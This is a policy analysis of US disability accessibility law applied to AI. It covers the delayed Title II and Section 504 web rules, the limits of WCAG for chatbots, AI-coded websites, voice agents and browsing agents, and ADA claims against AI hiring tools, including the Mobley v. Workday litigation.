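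In 2024 the department estimated that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by $1.5 to $1.9 billion a year with the original compliance dates, and by $1.3 billion with the later dates it has now adopted. This suggests that the delay lowers the rule's net benefits by roughly $200 million a year or more. The department says the original dates would not have delivered those benefits on time, because many governments were going to miss them.

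The National Federation of the Blind raises a different objection, that the calculation assumes governments spend nothing in year 1, although they had already had two years to prepare. A county that finished its website in March 2026 saves none of the first-year cost, so the $2.775 billion estimate is probably too high.

### The health department's version

Hospitals, clinics, universities and others that take money from the Department of Health and Human Services face nearly the same rule under Section 504. The department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) also delayed that rule's compliance dates by a year. Recipients with 15 or more employees now have until May 11, 2027, and smaller ones until May 10, 2028. The extension appeared in the *Federal Register* on May 11, 2026, the day the larger recipients were due to comply.

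The health department had more detailed evidence of difficulty than the Justice Department, but not much. The 18 counties that answered a National Association of Counties survey reported that repairing PDFs was slow and expensive. The association judged the Justice Department's cost estimates accurate or too high, but still above what counties had budgeted. The National League of Cities reported that one city of about 275,000 people would need 1,300 staff hours, less than eight months' work for one person. It also reported estimates of up to $70,000 a year for repairs, but did not give the size of the city. That would be 3.5 percent of a $2 million town budget.

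The health department also repeated the arguments about lawsuits, inaccessible AI content and course materials, but not the claim about AI repair tools.

Unlike the Justice Department, it estimated what disabled people would lose from the delay. At a 7 percent discount rate, the delay would save recipients $803.1 million over ten years and cost $1,436.8 million in lost benefits, a net loss of $633.7 million. At 3 percent, the net loss would be $823.2 million. The department defended the delay by saying that some savings are hard to price, such as legal fees and the work of documenting an undue burden. At the 7 percent rate, those savings would have to exceed $633.7 million to outweigh the losses. The Federation doubts that recipients will save much on documentation, because they have to decide whether they have a defense either way.

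The health department acknowledged receiving no recent comments on the web rules from disabled people or their organizations. It said it expected colleges to make course materials accessible for an enrolled student who needs them. The Federation's complaint cites an example from the department's 2024 rule, in which a law student waited six to eight weeks for the materials for one class and had to pay half the cost.

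### The lawsuit

Advocates had tried to prevent the delay. LFLegal, a disability rights law site, urged readers in *title ii action needed* (2026) to ask for meetings with the White House office reviewing the Justice Department's plan. The National Federation of the Blind's *Braille Monitor July 2026* (2026) reports that two of the Federation's representatives met Justice Department officials three times.

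On May 21, 2026, the Federation sued both departments in the federal district court in Maryland. It asked the court to throw out both extensions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules. According to Jenkins and Vu (2026), writing for the law firm Seyfarth, the Federation claims that the departments skipped the public comments the act requires and that their reasoning was "arbitrary and capricious".

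The first claim looks strong, at least against the Justice Department. An agency can skip advance comments for "good cause", and the department said it had run out of time. But the letters it relied on from the higher education associations and the Office of Advocacy were dated May 12, 2025, more than eleven months before it acted, and the 2023 comment period had lasted only 60 days. The department also argued that new comments were unnecessary because the considerations were "materially identical" to those of 2023, which seems to conflict with its claim to have found new information. The deadline for smaller governments was still a year away, so it created no emergency.

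The health department can also argue that it did not have to seek comments, because the act exempts rules about grants and benefits from that requirement. The department promised in 1971 not to use the exemption, but withdrew the promise in 2025. The Federation says the withdrawal was also unlawful.

On the second claim, the Federation argues that the departments ignored the harm to disabled people and obvious alternatives, such as extra time only for governments that could not comply. It describes barriers its members have faced. Andrew Slater could not finish an application for unemployment benefits on the Illinois website with his screen reader. He spent hours on the phone with agents, who often suggested steps that were just as inaccessible. Sina Bahram had to pay an agent to register a company in North Carolina because the state's portal did not work for him. Advocates interviewed for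 *The Justice Department Just Shut Disabled People Out of Essential Online Services* (Dhenin, 2026) also worried about voting. The original dates would have required the larger governments' websites to meet the standard before the November 2026 midterm elections.

The Federation sees the delay as an attempt to repeal the rule without going through the repeal process. The Justice Department classified the extension as a deregulatory action under a Trump executive order that requires agencies to identify ten regulations to repeal for each new one. The department therefore had a political reason to want the delay, though the worries about staffing may also have been sincere.

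No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, and the new deadlines still stood. On November 28, *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* (Nordqvist, 2026) gave them as the current deadlines. The Justice Department still offers governments a guide to preparing for the rule, *State and Local Governments* (2026), on a page dated July 29.

### Will the rule itself change?

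Both departments said they planned further rulemaking on the rule's requirements and would consider publishing a proposal during the extra year. The Justice Department asked for ideas that would make the rule cheaper for small governments. It said it expected to apply the rule on the new dates if it published no proposal and found no grounds for further delay. In *Justice Department Delays Web Accessibility Requirements; Federation Calls for Immediate Reversal*, the National Federation of the Blind wrote of further changes, "we expect nothing good".

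Neither department appears to have published such a proposal by early December 2026. The Justice Department's last proposal took almost nine months to become final. At that pace, the department would have had to publish a new one by early August 2026 to change the rule in the ordinary way before April 26, 2027. It could go faster, or it could issue another interim final rule and postpone the dates again.

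### Which gaps the case shows

Until April 2024, the law imposed a general duty but set no technical standard, and the duty went unenforced. Margie Donovan, another Federation member, has lived in the same California city for 15 years. The city's websites have never worked with her screen reader, and she has complained to its administrators without result. In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that the general duty and voluntary standards had not produced widespread access, so it wrote a specific rule.

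Since then, the gap has come from postponing the rule. It is hard to call the rule out of date, because the department did not change its requirements in 2026 and a county could start following them today. Halting AI development would not help, because governments would still have the same PDFs to repair and the same staff to repair them, and the AI tool the department is waiting for would never arrive.

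## Fixed technical standards applied to AI products

The Justice Department's web rule requires counties to meet WCAG 2.1, a standard that W3C finished in June 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This may be an example of the pacing problem, depending on whether the 2018 criteria already describe the barriers that AI products create.

### Why American rules name an old version

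An agency makes WCAG binding by naming it in a regulation and declaring it part of the rule, a method called incorporation by reference. Federal publishing rules allow this only for a specific edition, which the Office of the Federal Register must approve. Later editions have no legal effect until the agency makes a new rule.

There are good reasons for this. People who can be sued under a rule should be able to find out what it says, and an agency should hear objections before it changes their duties. If the reference updated itself, W3C, a private consortium whose members include the largest technology companies, could change the legal duties of every county in the United States. (The changeable pages that the Justice Department complained about in 2026 only explain the criteria.)

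A static reference can be out of date on the day it takes effect. The department proposed WCAG 2.1 in August 2023, W3C published 2.2 two months later, and the final rule kept 2.1. Version 2.2 added nine criteria, six of them at level A or AA, and the rule lacks those six. They require, for example, that buttons be big enough or far enough apart to hit, that users who cannot drag an item have another way to move it, and that logging in not depend on remembering something or solving a puzzle.

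A county can follow WCAG 2.2, so the older version disadvantages people whose county does only what the law requires. Counties may find WCAG 3 harder to adopt, because a page built to its new structure might not automatically meet the 2018 criteria.

### Ways of staying current

Section 508, which covers federal agencies' own technology, shows how long a static reference can last. The U.S. Access Board issued the first standards in December 2000 and did not replace them until January 2017. The original standards had their own list of 16 requirements for web pages, one of which allowed a text-only copy as a last resort. Agencies had until January 2018 to meet the new standards, which use WCAG 2.0. W3C published WCAG 2.1 five months later, but federal agencies still follow 2.0.

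Technology does not explain much of that wait. According to *Legal Aspects of Interface Accessibility in the U.S*, written while the revision was under way, the board published drafts in March 2010 and December 2011, the second of which proposed WCAG 2.0 as the benchmark. The board adopted that same version five years later.

Canada avoids this problem by adopting each new edition of its standard automatically. But this means banks and government departments can acquire new duties without a regulator first considering what they will cost.

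In the European Union, a company can follow a harmonised standard, which is one that the European Commission requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that the company meets the general requirements of the European Accessibility Act that the standard covers. A company can use another method but has to show that it works. A new edition of a standard gets this legal effect only when the Commission lists it, so the Commission checks each edition but legislators do not have to vote again.

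Updating technical standards can be slow. The edition of EN 301 549 that uses WCAG 2.1 dates from 2021. In 2022 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies for a revision to support the European Accessibility Act, and they planned to move to WCAG 2.2. The revision was still unfinished when the Act began to apply in June 2025. The Act lets the Commission write technical specifications itself if the standards bodies take too long.

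Another option is to let organizations depart from the standard. Section 508's standards and the 2024 web rule both accept a different design if it gives disabled people substantially equivalent or better access. This allows inventions that W3C has not considered, but the organization has to prove its design is as good, so a county's lawyer will usually prefer to follow the standard.

Section 508 also has functional criteria for anything its technical criteria miss. For example, a product must have at least one way to use it without sight and one without speech. *Legal Aspects of Interface Accessibility in the U.S* argues for rules of this type and gives a 2010 American law on communications technology as an example of the alternative. That law required video players to support captions, but for screens smaller than 13 inches only if this was "achievable". Within a few years people were watching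 captioned video on their phones. The article also points out that a rule written around particular solutions would probably have left out touchscreens, which blind people now use every day.

Congress could also require agencies to revisit their standards. The Websites and Software Applications Accessibility Act, first introduced in 2022, would have the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission write digital accessibility rules and review them periodically, but Congress has not passed it. Review deadlines would make it harder for agencies to neglect old standards, though agencies often miss deadlines and could review a standard without changing it.

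### A chatbot whose answers appear word by word

Text on an ordinary web page stays in place, but a chat window keeps adding new text, which a blind user's screen reader announces only if the page's code marks that area as a "live region". WCAG's criterion 4.1.3, Status Messages, requires code that lets a screen reader announce such updates without the user having to look for them. W3C added the criterion in 2018, after WCAG 2.0. Counties will have to meet it from April 2027, but federal agencies still use WCAG 2.0 and so have no matching criterion for their own chatbots.

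Puri and Dixon (2026), in *Designing AI for Real Users*, list common faults in shops' customer service chatbots. Most of them match a criterion, and so do two other faults that W3C dealt with in WCAG 2.2:

| Fault in the chat window | Criterion | In WCAG since |
|---|---|---|
| The send button has no label in the code | 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value | 2008 |
| A keyboard user cannot get out of the window | 2.1.2 No Keyboard Trap | 2008 |
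| The keyboard position jumps around illogically | 2.4.3 Focus Order | 2008 |
| The screen reader does not announce a reply | 4.1.3 Status Messages | 2018 |
| A floating chat window hides the item the user has reached | 2.4.11 Focus Not Obscured | 2023 |
| The chat link is in a different place on each page | 3.2.6 Consistent Help | 2023 |
| The screen reader reads the reply in fragments | None that clearly applies | – |
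| The reply is wrong | None | – |

If a chatbot updates the live region with every word it displays, a screen reader may read out fragments of sentences or keep interrupting itself. Because the code does signal each change, the chat window could pass 4.1.3 and still be very hard to use. Puri and Dixon describe a related fault in Microsoft's Windows Copilot, where screen readers announced only part of a response and the speech did not match the visible chat.

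Designers know how to make chatbots more accessible. The research chatbot in *Touching or Chatting* (2026) was developed with a blind co-author. Hidden live regions prompt a screen reader to announce that the AI is thinking and to read out its response, and a label before each message identifies the speaker. Each message is also a heading, so a user can jump back to an earlier answer.

Companies often neglect even basic accessibility. In *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots*, Rajmohan, Desai and Das (2025) tested 106 working chatbots with three automated tools and a partly manual one. More than 80 percent had at least one critical accessibility fault. The chatbots' average accessibility score on Google's Lighthouse tool was 87 out of 100, so a chatbot can score well and still have a fault that prevents someone from using it. The chatbots came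 from industry directories and searches for lists such as the top ten in banking, so they are not a random sample.

The replies themselves are harder to test. If a chatbot answers with a chart, the chart needs a text alternative like any other image, but nobody can check every chart the chatbot might produce. WCAG has a criterion on reading level that would help some people with intellectual disabilities, but it is at level AAA, which laws usually leave out.

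### A page written by a coding model

The old criteria work best on websites that AI writes. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested 90 websites that three coding agents built using four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The sites were course catalogs, meal planners and travel journals with charts. The prompts described what each site should do but did not mention accessibility. The researchers went through each site's pages and functions while running three automated checkers.

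All 90 sites had violations, with an average of 80 failing elements per site. The sites broke 13 criteria, of which 11 date from 2008, one from 2018 and one from 2023. Every site had text with too little contrast, which has been a violation since 2008, so every site would have failed even Section 508's older standard. The 2023 criterion, on the size of buttons and other targets, accounts for about 130 of roughly 7,400 failures. That share probably understates what WCAG 2.2 adds, because automated checkers can test few of its new criteria.

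A count of failures is a poor measure of how hard a site is to use. Three blind testers tried one site from each project. They reported two or three problems each on the travel journal, where the checkers had flagged 25 elements, and five, seven and ten problems on the meal planner, where the checkers had flagged 15.

Eighty of the sites passed every functional test. But no agent ran an accessibility check on its own work, even though accessibility came up at least once in about half of the runs whose reasoning the researchers could read. When the researchers gave agents accessibility instructions for 24 matched sites, the average accessibility score rose from 88 to 92 out of 100, but the score for working features fell from 97 to 78. Some repairs also created new barriers. For example, an agent might give a button a more descriptive hidden label that no longer contained the visible words,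 so a person using voice control who said those words would get no response.

Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report* found a larger benefit from accessibility instructions than Huq did. Its benchmark gave eight models 32 page-building tasks, five times each. When the prompt didn't mention accessibility, 12 percent of the results passed the benchmark's checks. The pass rate rose to 60 percent with basic instructions, and to 86 percent with a more detailed package and a round of review. The difference from Huq's results may be partly due to the test, since Microsoft checks individual pages against a selected list of common faults. In both studies, prompts that asked for accessibility usually produced more accessible results.

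This looks more like an enforcement problem than an outdated standard. A city that publishes an AI-coded permit form with pale gray text violates a criterion that has not changed since 2008, and anyone can confirm the violation with a free checker.

### What the million-page scans show

WebAIM's scans cover the web as a whole. WebAIM (2024) found WCAG failures on 95.9 percent of the top million home pages, with an average of 56.8 errors per page, and WebAIM (2025) found them on 94.8 percent, with an average of 51. In 2026 the share was 95.9 percent again, and WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) gives the average as 56.1 errors.

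Gullo writes that the 2026 result wiped out six years of progress, but it undid only the 2025 gain. Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, lists the figures for every year since 2019, when the rate was 97.8 percent. Ott thinks a statistician would probably call the latest change normal variation. Chance alone could not move the rate by 1.1 points in a sample of a million pages, but the sample and the test also change. In 2024, for example, WebAIM switched to a different list of websites and made its checker more thorough, and said this might explain some of that year's changes. The 1.1-point improvement in 2025 was also the largest in the series, so 2025 may have been the unusual year.

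WebAIM's conclusion, quoted in Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026), named third-party code and "automated or AI-assisted coding practices" as possible causes. But the scan checks only finished pages, so it cannot show who or what wrote them. The average home page also grew from 1,173 elements in 2024 to 1,437 in 2026, which creates more chances for error whoever writes the code.

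The scan also covers only the home pages of popular sites, where vibe coding is probably less common than on the sites of small local businesses. It misses many faults, too, as popular automated tools all detect less than half of accessibility errors, according to HTTP Archive (2025), which runs a similar survey of 17 million sites.

It is uncertain whether AI writes less accessible pages than people do. AIMAC, a benchmark from the GAAD Foundation and the software company ServiceNow, asks models to write web pages using prompts that don't mention accessibility. Across 37 models, the government pages averaged 9.4 violations, while WebAIM found an average of 37.2 errors on real government home pages. This is weak evidence that AI does better, because the two used different checkers and a real home page has to do far more than a sample one. Settling the question would require comparing pages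 of the same kind whose authorship is known.

### A voice-only assistant

If a county replaces its benefits phone line with an AI voice agent, a deaf resident cannot hear it. The agent may also misunderstand a resident whose speech is slurred after a stroke, or mistake a pause for the end of a sentence and start talking. No version of WCAG covers these problems, because WCAG is about web content, and neither a phone call nor a smart speaker has any.

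If the county puts the same agent on its website, at least two WCAG criteria from 2008 probably apply. One requires a page's functions to work from a keyboard, so a page that accepts only speech would fail it. The other requires a transcript for prerecorded audio. WCAG counts audio as live only if it captures a real-world event, so a synthesized reply is arguably prerecorded, although the criterion was written with podcasts in mind.

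The gap is therefore about the channel, and it is older than generative AI, since companies were using automated phone menus long before 2018. Other rules already cover some of it. The Justice Department's general regulation for state and local governments requires automated phone systems to communicate effectively, in real time, with people who use text telephones or relay services, in which a third party passes messages between text and speech. Section 508's functional criteria require a federal agency's voice agent to have a way to use it without speech and a way to use it without hearing. These rules would require the county or agency to offer an alternative, but neither sets how long a voice agent must wait for someone who speaks slowly.

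### An agent that operates websites

A blind traveler might ask an AI agent to book a train instead of struggling with the railway's website, and the agent could well succeed where the traveler would not. An AI agent operated Huq's 90 websites to write the functional tests. Most of the sites passed all of the tests, but the blind testers ran into problems on every site they tried.

WCAG applies to the railway's website and to the agent's own web interface, including the box where the traveler types the request and the button that stops the agent. It covers little of what happens between them. To prevent mistakes, Criterion 3.3.4, from 2008, requires a site that sells something to let buyers reverse the purchase, correct errors, or review the details and confirm. If the agent does the booking, it receives the review page and presses "confirm", so the railway meets the criterion even though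 the traveler has not reviewed the purchase. The agent could show its own summary first, but WCAG governs only whether a screen reader can read that summary, not whether it mentions that the ticket is nonrefundable.

Many agents also show a moving picture of the browser as they work. A sighted user can notice a wrong date and stop the agent. If that picture counts as live video, no criterion at level A or AA requires a running description of it. A label such as "live view" would then be enough.

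The traveler may also want to know why the agent picked the 7:15 train, but researchers have rarely studied such explanations with blind users. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations of AI decisions with users. Most of the explanations relied on visual formats, such as bar charts and heat maps, and only one study included participants who reported a visual impairment. WCAG requires a chart to have a text alternative, but a list of forty numbers could satisfy that requirement without explaining the decision. In the paper's own small trial, non-visual users understood simplified explanations better than detailed ones.

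Finally, the railway may block automated visitors altogether. WCAG lets a site use a puzzle to keep out bots as long as people with different disabilities have another way to pass it, and it does not require the site to admit an agent acting for a disabled customer. The closest requirement is the login criterion in version 2.2, which a site can meet by letting a password manager fill in the password. American counties must follow the 2018 version, which does not include that criterion.

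## General discrimination law applied to AI decisions

WCAG does not cover whether a score or ranking is fair, so people who want to challenge a decision that software made or influenced have to use general discrimination law, most of which is older than the software. Under Title I of the ADA, a case about an AI hiring tool depends partly on whether the statute's wording covers what the tool does and partly on whether the rejected applicant can prove what happened. In American courts so far, proof has been the bigger obstacle.

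### How a hiring tool can break the ADA

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title I against private employers. In the EEOC's *The ADA and AI* (2022), it described three common ways in which an employer's use of hiring software can breach the Act:

- The employer fails to provide a reasonable accommodation that an applicant needs for the software to rate them accurately.
- The software screens out a disabled person who could do the job.
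- The software asks about disability, or works as a medical examination, before the employer has made a conditional offer.

If an applicant with limited use of their hands has to take a timed knowledge test with a keyboard and trackpad, the score would partly measure how fast they can type. If the applicant reports the problem, the employer must offer another format, such as spoken answers, unless that would cause undue hardship. The applicant doesn't have to mention the ADA or use the word "accommodation", and can tell the software vendor instead of the employer. The EEOC thought an employer would probably be liable if its vendor ignored the request, even if the employer never heard about it.

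But applicants can only ask for a change to something they know about. The EEOC gave the example of an employer that rates its staff partly by keystrokes per minute. A blind employee who dictates instead of typing would get a poor rating and might never learn why. The agency recommended telling people in advance what a tool measures and how, but it could not require this.

A March 2025 complaint against Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, concerns this duty. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and other groups filed it with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and had applied for a promotion. She had to do an automated video interview on software from the vendor HireVue. She says Intuit refused her request for a human captioner, so she had to rely on automatic captions full of errors. Intuit then turned her down and advised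 her to practice "active listening".

Intuit denied the allegations, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used its AI scoring. Even if HireVue is right, the accommodation claim is hardly affected, because it depends on whether the applicant could follow the interview, not on whether a manager or an algorithm marked her answers.

Screen-outs are harder to spot because the criterion may seem unrelated to disability. One of the EEOC's examples was a chatbot that rejects everyone with a long employment gap, including an applicant who had stopped work for medical treatment. Another was video interview software that judges problem-solving from speech patterns and gives a low score to someone with a speech impediment. An employer might also require a score of 90 percent on a video game that measures memory, which would exclude a blind applicant with an excellent memory.

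Vendors often advertise that they have "validated" a tool, which means they have evidence that it measures something important for the job. That evidence is about people in general, so a memory game could be a good test for most applicants and useless for a blind one.

A tool can also accurately predict how someone would perform under ordinary conditions when the law would require the employer to change those conditions. The EEOC described a test that gives a low score to an applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder because they are easily distracted. The applicant might well struggle in a noisy office, but the employer may have to give them a quiet workstation or let them wear noise-canceling headphones. Similarly, a chatbot that rejects cashier applicants who cannot stand for long would reject wheelchair users who may only need a lower cash register.

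Someone who sues over being screened out by a hiring criterion can rely on its effect on one disabled person or on a class of disabled people. An employer that claims business necessity as a defense must also show that no reasonable accommodation would have let the applicant meet the criterion.

The ban on asking about disability before a job offer protects everyone, so applicants without disabilities can complain too. The EEOC did not think the ban covered a personality test that asks whether friends would describe an applicant as "generally optimistic". An applicant with major depression who answers no and is rejected might still have a screen-out claim. AI complicates the ban because software may be able to infer a health condition from a voice recording without asking any questions. The EEOC's reading probably covers that case, since it applied the ban to any tool that employers could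 use to identify an applicant's medical conditions.

The ban on asking applicants whether they are disabled also makes it harder to find out whether a tool is fair, because employers cannot easily compare disabled applicants' results with everyone else's.

### Why group averages miss disability

Employers and vendors commonly check a hiring tool for race or sex bias by comparing pass rates. As a rule of thumb, federal guidelines from 1978 treat a group's pass rate as a warning sign if it is less than four fifths of the most successful group's rate. The EEOC warned that a vendor who calls a tool "bias-free" has usually done this kind of check and has not tested for disability bias. The 1978 guidelines do not apply to disability discrimination, and the same check would work badly there.

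Suppose 1,060 people record answers for interview software. Sixty of them are disabled, including ten with speech impairments.

| Applicants | Number | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to non-disabled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | – |
| Disabled, all | 60 | 15 | 25% | 0.83 |
| Speech impairment | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Other disabilities | 50 | 15 | 30% | 1.00 |

The software rejected every applicant with a speech impairment, but it still meets the 0.8 threshold because the ratio for disabled applicants as a whole is 0.83. The other 50 disabled applicants passed at the same rate as non-disabled applicants, which raised the overall ratio. If one more of them had failed, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the check would have flagged the software.

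The problem would be harder to detect in a larger group of disabled applicants. If 200 disabled people applied, including the same ten with speech impairments, and 30 percent of the other 190 passed, the ratio would be 0.95.

Checking each kind of disability separately would help, but the groups are small. Even if software with a 30 percent pass rate treated everyone fairly, it would reject everyone in a given group of ten about 3 percent of the time, and everyone in a group of three about a third of the time. An employer with three speech-impaired applicants could therefore learn almost nothing from their results. Most employers could not make this check anyway, because they don't know which applicants have a speech impairment. The EEOC noted the same problem with the people on whom vendors test their tools.

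Categories such as "speech impairment" are also broad. The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* points out that a disability affects each person differently. A state agency that ensures its software is fair to blind applicants can still break the law if the software discriminates against people with autism or epilepsy.

A better method is to test the software directly. A vendor could record people with and without speech impairments giving the same answers and compare the scores. The résumé experiment with ChatGPT similarly changed only the items that mentioned disability. Nobody has to ask applicants about their health, and a few dozen recordings might be enough. But the vendor must first think to test for speech impairments, and Title I does not require anyone to run the test. The Justice Department only advises employers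 to examine their tools before and during use.

Title I doesn't depend on group averages, so a single applicant with a speech impairment can bring a screen-out claim however well other disabled applicants did. In that respect, the 1990 statute fits disability better than the statistics companies use to audit AI. But to bring a claim, the applicant has to find out that the software marked them down for their speech.

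### The 2022 guidance and its removal

In May 2022, the EEOC and the Justice Department announced their guidance together in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and EEOC Warn Against Disability Discrimination*. The EEOC also published tips for job applicants. The Justice Department's document covers state and local government employers. One of its examples is a county that judges applicants' skills with face and voice analysis that may screen out qualified people with autism or speech impairments.

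Neither document had the force of law. The EEOC wrote that it was applying principles already in the ADA and its regulations, not making new policy. This let it move quickly, since an agency can publish guidance without a rulemaking. Regulators were not late here, as the agencies released the guidance six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it already covered chatbots, résumé scanners and interview software.

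The EEOC then took down its ADA document. In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to review the previous administration's AI policies and suspend any that conflicted with American "AI dominance". Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), a law firm note, cites this order as a reason the EEOC began removing guidance after Andrea Lucas became its acting chair. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), another law firm's annual review, lists the ADA document among those removed, along with a 2023 document on AI and race or sex discrimination.

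A writer in the National Law Review later found one surviving EEOC page on AI and the ADA, with a YouTube video and links that no longer worked. In July 2026, the Justice Department's guidance was still on its ADA website and still directed readers to the EEOC's document for more detail. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund keeps a copy of that document, but employers can no longer take it as the agency's current view.

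The reason was a change of administration, and nothing suggests that technology had made the document outdated. A chatbot that rejects people with employment gaps raises the same legal question whether it follows a simple rule or runs on a large language model.

On April 23, 2025, Trump went further with a second order, Executive Order 14281. It directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact theory when they enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Under that theory, a practice's unequal effect on a group can show discrimination without proof of intent. In September 2025, the EEOC told its field offices to close pending disparate-impact charges. It has also eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labor economists, whom it would need for a case based on an algorithm's results.

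A president can tell agencies which cases to bring but cannot repeal a statute. The ADA still forbids screening out people with disabilities and requires accommodation, and employers can still be liable for a vendor's tool, as Husch Blackwell's *AI and Workplace Discrimination* noted after the removals. Individuals can still sue, and judges do not have to follow the order.

The order should also not affect a complaint like the one against Intuit. Refusing a captioner is a failure to accommodate, and employers may not ask about illness before making an offer, so neither claim depends on an unequal effect on a group. The order's effect on screen-out claims is less certain. These claims need no proof of intent, so an official could treat them as disparate-impact claims, but the ADA lets an individual bring one over their own rejection.

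In practice, applicants mainly lost free help from the EEOC. Before suing under Title I, an applicant must file a charge with the agency, usually within 180 days, or 300 if a state or local law also covers the case. The agency can then investigate and ask the employer for records. If it closes the charge early, the applicant can still sue but has to find the evidence and pay for a lawyer. The EEOC was never very active in this area, though. Seyfarth Shaw reports that even before the order, the agency had not brought its own case against an employer over AI. Its main contribution was a brief in someone else's lawsuit.

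### Mobley v. Workday: can a software vendor be liable?

Derek Mobley filed that lawsuit in February 2023 against Workday, whose software employers use to collect and sort job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. The hundred or so rejections mentioned earlier were his, and he said they went back to 2017.

Judge Rita Lin reviewed Mobley's allegations in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He said he had applied for a job at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing very similar work on contract, and for one at the insurer Unum, where he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m. Many employers also required him to take a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. His disability claim relied on the argument that people with depression and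 anxiety tend to do worse on such tests.

The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him rewrite it. When Workday tried to have the new version dismissed too, the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley. The brief compared Workday to tax software, which counts as a tax preparer under federal tax rules if it gives more than "mere mechanical assistance".

The main legal question was whether Workday could be liable, since it had not turned Mobley down for a job at Workday. The federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability apply to employers and employment agencies. On July 12, 2024, Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers. Mobley had found the openings himself. But all three laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. If employers had given Workday the task of rejecting applicants, as Mobley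 alleged, it was their agent and could itself be liable.

Workday argued that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do, citing a 1993 appellate decision that supervisors are not personally liable for discrimination. Lin thought the reasoning of that decision did not apply, because it protected individuals with limited resources, whose employers already had every reason to control them. At the hearing, she asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject every graduate of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know what it does. Without agent liability, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

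Workday also said that any change was a matter for Congress. Lin replied that there was "no need to wait for a legislative fix", because Congress had already dealt with the problem by including agents.

Lin found nothing in the statutes or earlier cases that treats an automated agent differently from a human one. In 1982, an appellate court held a company liable for running a retirement plan that paid women less, based on life-expectancy tables. If Workday were right, Lin wrote, that company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation. She said that distinguishing software from human decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

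Under the ruling, if an employer uses a spreadsheet program to filter out everyone over 40, the company that makes the program is not the employer's agent, because the program is not involved in choosing whom to hire. Nor is the company whose email program delivers the rejections. The court treated Workday differently because its tools allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others.

Lin's ruling is the best evidence so far that a general duty can cover AI without new legislation. She relied on a definition that Congress wrote decades earlier and a precedent about pension tables. But she is a trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow her, and at that stage she had to assume Mobley's allegations were true. Workday says its customers decide whom to reject.

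Mobley lost his claims of intentional discrimination because, even if Workday knew that its tools had unequal effects, that would not show it intended them. His disparate-impact claims, including the one about disability, went ahead. For these he had to identify a practice, an unequal effect on a group and a causal link between them. Lin found the claims plausible based on his long run of rejections and their timing, together with his allegations about biased training data and the personality tests. She compared his record to one employer rejecting 100 qualified applicants.

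According to the plaintiffs' later filings, summarized in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance independently of the others, about one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would get no offers. This comparison favors Mobley, because one person's applications are not independent. They all rest on the same résumé, and people rarely send 100 applications unless employers keep turning them down. Mobley's record is a good reason to look at the software's data, but it cannot show that the software caused the rejections or that disability had anything to do with them.

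### Cancer, asthma and gaps in a résumé

The case then grew, mainly on the age claim. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let other applicants over 40 join that claim as a nationwide group, called a collective. Federal age discrimination law lets people opt in this way, but the ADA does not, so the disability claim stayed with Mobley. In November 2025 he asked to add three more plaintiffs, including Jill Hughes, who brought her own disability claim.

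On March 6, 2026, Lin dismissed the ADA claim of Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, because there were "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities, according to HR Dive (2026). Mobley could point to personality tests that might detect depression, but nothing in the complaint connected a test or a score to cancer or asthma. Lin allowed Hughes to amend the claim because it was not clear that an amended version would fail.

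In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, employment lawyer Bussing doubts that a screening tool could tell from an application that someone has cancer or asthma. But Bussing expects the argument that AI can infer things an applicant never disclosed to succeed in a later case with different facts.

The plaintiffs rewrote the claim that same month to allege that Workday's tools use proxies for illness, meaning information that often goes with it, such as interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns that look like treatment and recovery. On June 22, 2026, Lin let the claim go ahead.

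Lin refused to dismiss the claim that the software can weed out people through "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps, as the American Bazaar (2026) reported, but her reason was procedural. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday objected to the proxy theory as new material that Hughes had no permission to add, and Lin decided that the permission she had given covered it. She did not decide that marking applicants down for employment gaps is illegal, or that Workday's tools do it, although some reports, including the American Bazaar's, made the decision sound like a ruling on proxies.

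The EEOC's chatbot example suggests that Hughes may have an easier argument than the one Bussing doubts. A tool can screen someone out because of cancer without detecting the cancer. If Hughes missed a year of work because of chemotherapy, and the tool lowers the score of everyone with a gap that long, then her disability lowered her score. She would still have to prove that the tool did this, and an employer might argue that the job requires recent experience.

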